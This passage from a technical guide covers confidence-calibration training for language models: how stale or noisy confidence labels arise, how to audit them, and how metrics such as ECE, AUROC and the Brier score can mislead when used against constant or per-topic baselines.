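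If the training set doesn't need to teach new facts, a simpler option is to update only the model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, their model kept 93.1% accuracy on old facts and learned only 1% of the new ones. On Alpaca, it improved less at following instructions than the fully trained model did.

Training the answers first avoids making confidence labels for a model that is about to change. Wang and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning methods includes ReDoubt, which tunes confidence after the model has finished training for correct answers. With SFT, a developer could likewise finish all training on answers, sample from the resulting model, and then make the confidence labels. The confidence stage could still change the answers a little, but the labels would reflect the larger changes from the earlier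 training.

Relabelling in rounds means measuring again after each stretch of training. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) does this for reasoning models. In each round, the current model writes new reasoning, and the method labels the model's confidence at intermediate points, then trains the model to predict only those labels. It checks progress between rounds on a fixed validation set. The method is meant to shorten reasoning, so it doesn't directly test whether new rounds make confidence in final answers more accurate.

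Each round also repeats the sampling, so three rounds with ten samples for each of the 20,000 SocialIQA questions would take about 105 A100 hours instead of 35.

The starting model for each round also matters. Suppose the first round lowers accuracy from 57% to 50%, and the researcher makes new labels that average 50%. If training continues from the current model, accuracy may fall further, perhaps to 47%, which would make the new labels 3 points too high. If training restarts from the original model with the same answers and the new labels, accuracy should be close to 50% again. Restarting therefore seems better when most of the change comes from the answers in the training set, though this hasn't been tested either.

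Reinforcement learning does the most to avoid outdated labels because it needs no stored labels. Each reward depends on a new answer, so later rewards reflect any change in the model's accuracy during training. The main drawback is the extra work of generating and grading answers throughout training.

Wang and colleagues still begin with SFT on estimated labels. These labels can be somewhat out of date without ruining the result, because the later rewards can correct errors in stated confidence, as they did on GSM8K.

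## Checking the labels before training and the model after it

Researchers can't judge the quality of the labels from the training loss. In Cacioli's experiment, the loss ended at about 0.11 whether the labels were real or shuffled. Researchers need other checks, some of which they can run before training.

### Auditing the labels

A basic audit has four steps:

1. Plot the labels as a histogram.
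2. Draw a second set of samples for a few hundred questions and compute their labels again.
3. Grade a random subset of the answers by hand, without seeing the judge model's verdicts.
4. Measure how well the labels predict whether a fresh answer is right.

The histogram takes minutes and would have exposed the filter that left Cacioli with 87% of the labels at 95%.

The second set of samples measures sampling noise. If a question has a true accuracy of p and the two sets of N samples give p̂₁ and p̂₂, the expected squared difference is

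E[(p̂₁ − p̂₂)²] = 2p(1 − p) / N

Half the average squared difference is therefore an estimate of the labels' squared sampling error. It doesn't include grading errors, which a judge tends to repeat in both sets. Only the hand grades can reveal those errors, and they have to cover answers the judge passed as well as those it failed.

The table shows an audit with invented numbers. The researcher has 400 questions, and each label is the sampled accuracy over ten samples. In the third step, a person grades one answer to each of 25 random questions per row.

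| Label | Questions | Accuracy in the second set | Questions with a right fresh answer | Right answers the judge had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 0.03 | 4 | 5 of 25 |
| 10% to 40% | 50 | 0.28 | 14 | 2 of 25 |
| 50% to 90% | 70 | 0.70 | 49 | 1 of 25 |
| 100% | 160 | 0.96 | 154 | 0 of 25 |

Of the 400 labels, 280 are 0% or 100%, so the trained model will probably state mostly extreme values. Suppose the average squared difference between the two sets of labels is 0.016. The squared sampling error is then half that, 0.008, so a typical label is off by about 9 percentage points, which is tolerable.

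A worse problem is that the judge marked a right answer wrong on 5 of the 25 hand-graded questions labeled 0%. If that rate holds for the whole row, about 24 questions would teach the model to doubt right answers. The sample is small (the 95% interval runs from 9% to 39%), but even 9% would justify fixing the judge or the answer key before training.

The labels predict whether fresh answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.94 when the judge grades those answers. Applying the hand corrections to every row lowers the AUROC to about 0.87. The judge's repeated errors affected both the labels and the grades of the fresh answers, which made the labels look better than they were.

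An AUROC near 0.5 at this step would mean the labels contain nothing worth teaching. A high AUROC is harder to interpret when the labels are sampled accuracies, because those are already calculated from the answer key for the same questions.

Agreement scores don't have this advantage. On the test sets of Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini's raw agreement scores had an AUROC of 0.71 on MMLU-PRO, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA. After training, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.68, 0.76 and 0.83. The trained model nearly matched the agreement scores on the first two test sets and beat them on the third, so the labels' AUROC is a rough guide to what training can achieve, not a strict limit.

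The researcher should repeat this test on the answers in the training examples, in case selecting the replies has made the labels useless for those answers.

### Testing the trained model

The researcher should measure accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately, using the same new questions before and after training. Steyvers and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each change with a paired bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's before and after results together, and recompute the change. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the recomputed changes as the interval.

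These intervals are wide when the model makes few mistakes. Meyer and colleagues tested whether averaging DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence with its agreement score improved AUROC. The model made nine errors on 99 questions, and the interval for the change in AUROC ran from −0.03 to 0.09.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence again using two equivalent wordings. The stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and it crossed a cutoff of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of the answers. These models had no confidence training, but a trained model also needs testing with wordings that were not in its training data.

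The next step is to sample from the trained model and recompute the labels. This separates two failures that both raise ECE. Suppose a question's label was 80% before training. If the trained model outputs 80% confidence but its sampled accuracy is now 60%, it learned the label, but the label is out of date. If it outputs 95% and its sampled accuracy is still 80%, the label is still accurate, but the model didn't learn it.

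Comparing the trained model with two baselines then shows whether the labels taught it anything about individual questions. The first baseline is a copy trained on shuffled labels, which should have an AUROC of about 0.5, as Cacioli's did. The second gives every question the same confidence.

### What a constant can achieve

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 history questions and 40 of 100 chemistry questions right. If it states 60% confidence, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because all 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied.

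If the model instead states 80% on every history question and 40% on every chemistry question, ECE is still 0. Right history answers now rank above wrong chemistry answers, which puts 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs in the right order. Another 4,000 pairs are tied and count half, so AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600, or 0.71. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the model can detect its own errors, although its stated confidence depends only on the topic.

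The last row of the table adds an invented model that also separates easier from harder questions within each topic. In history, its stated confidence is 95% on 60 questions, of which it gets 57 right, and 57.5% on the other 40, of which it gets 23 right. In chemistry, its stated confidence is 70% on 40 questions, of which it gets 28 right, and 20% on the other 60, of which it gets 12 right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AUROC within topics |
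|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One constant per topic | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Varies within topics | 0 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The last column is the average of the AUROCs for the two topics. It is the best of these measures of whether the model learned more than topic averages.

*LADDER* (2026), which studies how well models assess their own accuracy by domain, includes both kinds of constant among its baselines. For a domain with s positive results out of n, its estimate is

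(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Three right answers out of three give 0.8 instead of 1, so a domain with few questions doesn't get an extreme constant.

The topic baseline matters because models seem to learn topic averages. Yax and colleagues compare part of what their models learned to what an outside observer could learn by watching them answer examples. That knowledge didn't carry over to distant topics, so the researcher should also test on topics absent from training.

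As a stricter control, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) recomputed AUROC using only pairs of questions with the same difficulty score. Its method's lead over ordinary stated confidence fell from 0.08 to 0.05, so part of the lead came from recognizing hard questions.

ECE alone can favour useless confidence scores. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets. Random numbers had a slightly better ECE than the model's stated confidence (0.223 against 0.235), but a worse AUROC (0.482 against 0.661).

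A low ECE is even easier to get with a strong model. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence can get a low ECE when accuracy is high. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 91.9% of the questions that Meyer and colleagues used. If it had stated 95% every time, its ECE in a single bin would have been 0.03, lower than the 0.048 they measured for its real confidence, even though the real confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.937.

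### Evaluation errors that hide bad labels

If the same judge grades answers for both the training labels and the test, the same grading errors can appear in both and make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

A check that takes less work is to keep only the test items on which a second model agrees with the stored label. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) did this and kept 1,028 of 1,065 items. The filtering barely changed ECE, which went from 0.143 to 0.138 before recalibration and from 0.073 to 0.070 after it. This check can't find errors that both models make.

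Training can also change how a model words its answers, and so how often the judge misgrades them. The original and trained models therefore each need their own hand-graded answers to correct for the judge's errors in a before-and-after comparison, as do the different models that Fiedler compared.

**Rebalancing the test set like the training set.** Steyvers and colleagues removed some of the questions with perfect agreement from both the training and test sets, which changed the measured quality of the same agreement scores before any training. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the scores' AUROC was 0.86 on the full set and 0.80 on the reduced test set, and on TriviaQA their ECE doubled. Drawing the test set at random from the original questions avoids this problem.

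**Dropping replies that a program can't read.** *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes accuracy over all replies but measures confidence only over those with a valid score. That is a common choice, and it does little harm if nearly every reply is valid. If a share u of the replies has no valid score, the ECE over all replies could be as high as

(1 − u) · ECE of the valid replies + u

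With 6% missing, a reported ECE of 0.05 could therefore hide one of up to 0.107.

Leaving unreadable replies out of the denominator can greatly inflate accuracy, as Cacioli's MMLU results show. The published accuracies fit only if he divided by the number of readable replies: 364 of 470 is 77.4% for the model trained on real labels, and 37 of 66 is 56.1% for the one trained on shuffled labels. Out of all 498 questions, the accuracies are 73.1% and 7.4%. The shuffled-label model seems to match the untrained model's 54.2% only because most of its replies are left out of the count. Reporting the share of unreadable replies, and the accuracy with those replies counted as wrong, would prevent this misreading.

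**Choosing bins that cancel errors.** Suppose a model states 82% confidence on 100 answers and gets 92 right, and states 88% on another 100 and gets 78 right. With bins of width 0.1, both groups share a bin with an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.85, so ECE is 0. With bins of width 0.05, they fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.10. Very narrow bins can inflate ECE because each holds few answers. If each bin holds 25 answers and accuracy is near 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of about 0.08 by chance.

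*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* computed ECE for the original confidences and two recalibrated versions under five binning rules. The original confidences scored between 0.133 and 0.156, and the three versions ranked in the same order under every rule. But the gap between the two recalibrated versions ranged from 0.014 to 0.035, so a small difference in ECE between two sets of labels may not mean much.

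*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. A simpler option is to also report the Brier score, which needs no bins.

### Tracing a symptom to the labels

Models state few distinct confidence values even without confidence training, so the researcher needs to compare the trained model with the model before that training. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

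Counting distinct values can miss this concentration, so Dai and Wang also report the entropy of the values. Gemini used 17 different numbers, but its entropy was 0.95 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit a model would have if it stated two values equally often.

If a trained model states only a few confidence values, the probabilities of its number tokens can show whether it has a finer signal that greedy decoding discards. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the probabilities of the tens and units digits. On one dataset, this turned 8 distinct values into 630. Average AUROC over all four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so most of the new distinctions did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that such averaging improved AUROC for every baseline it compared.

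The table lists likely causes, but other faults can produce the same symptoms, which is why each row includes a test.

| Symptom | Likely cause in the labels | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| All answers at 95% | High labels dominate, often because a filter removed questions the model gets wrong | Plot the labels before and after filtering, then retrain with the removed questions |
| Only two values stated | Most labels lie near 0% or 100%, and greedy decoding picks the more common one | Check the histogram for two peaks, then retrain with more intermediate labels |
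| Good ECE with poor AUROC | The labels hardly differ between questions, or don't predict which answers are right | Compare the model with a constant, and measure the labels' AUROC on fresh answers |
| Good AUROC overall, about 0.5 within topics | The labels reflect only topic averages | Compare the model with one constant per topic |
| Falling accuracy | The labels are attached to wrong or rare answers, which the model learns too | Retrain with the loss on the confidence tokens only and see whether accuracy holds, then recompute the labels |
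| Good ECE in testing, poor calibration in use | The labels and the test share a judge's errors or the same rebalancing | Grade test answers by hand, and test on the original mix of questions |
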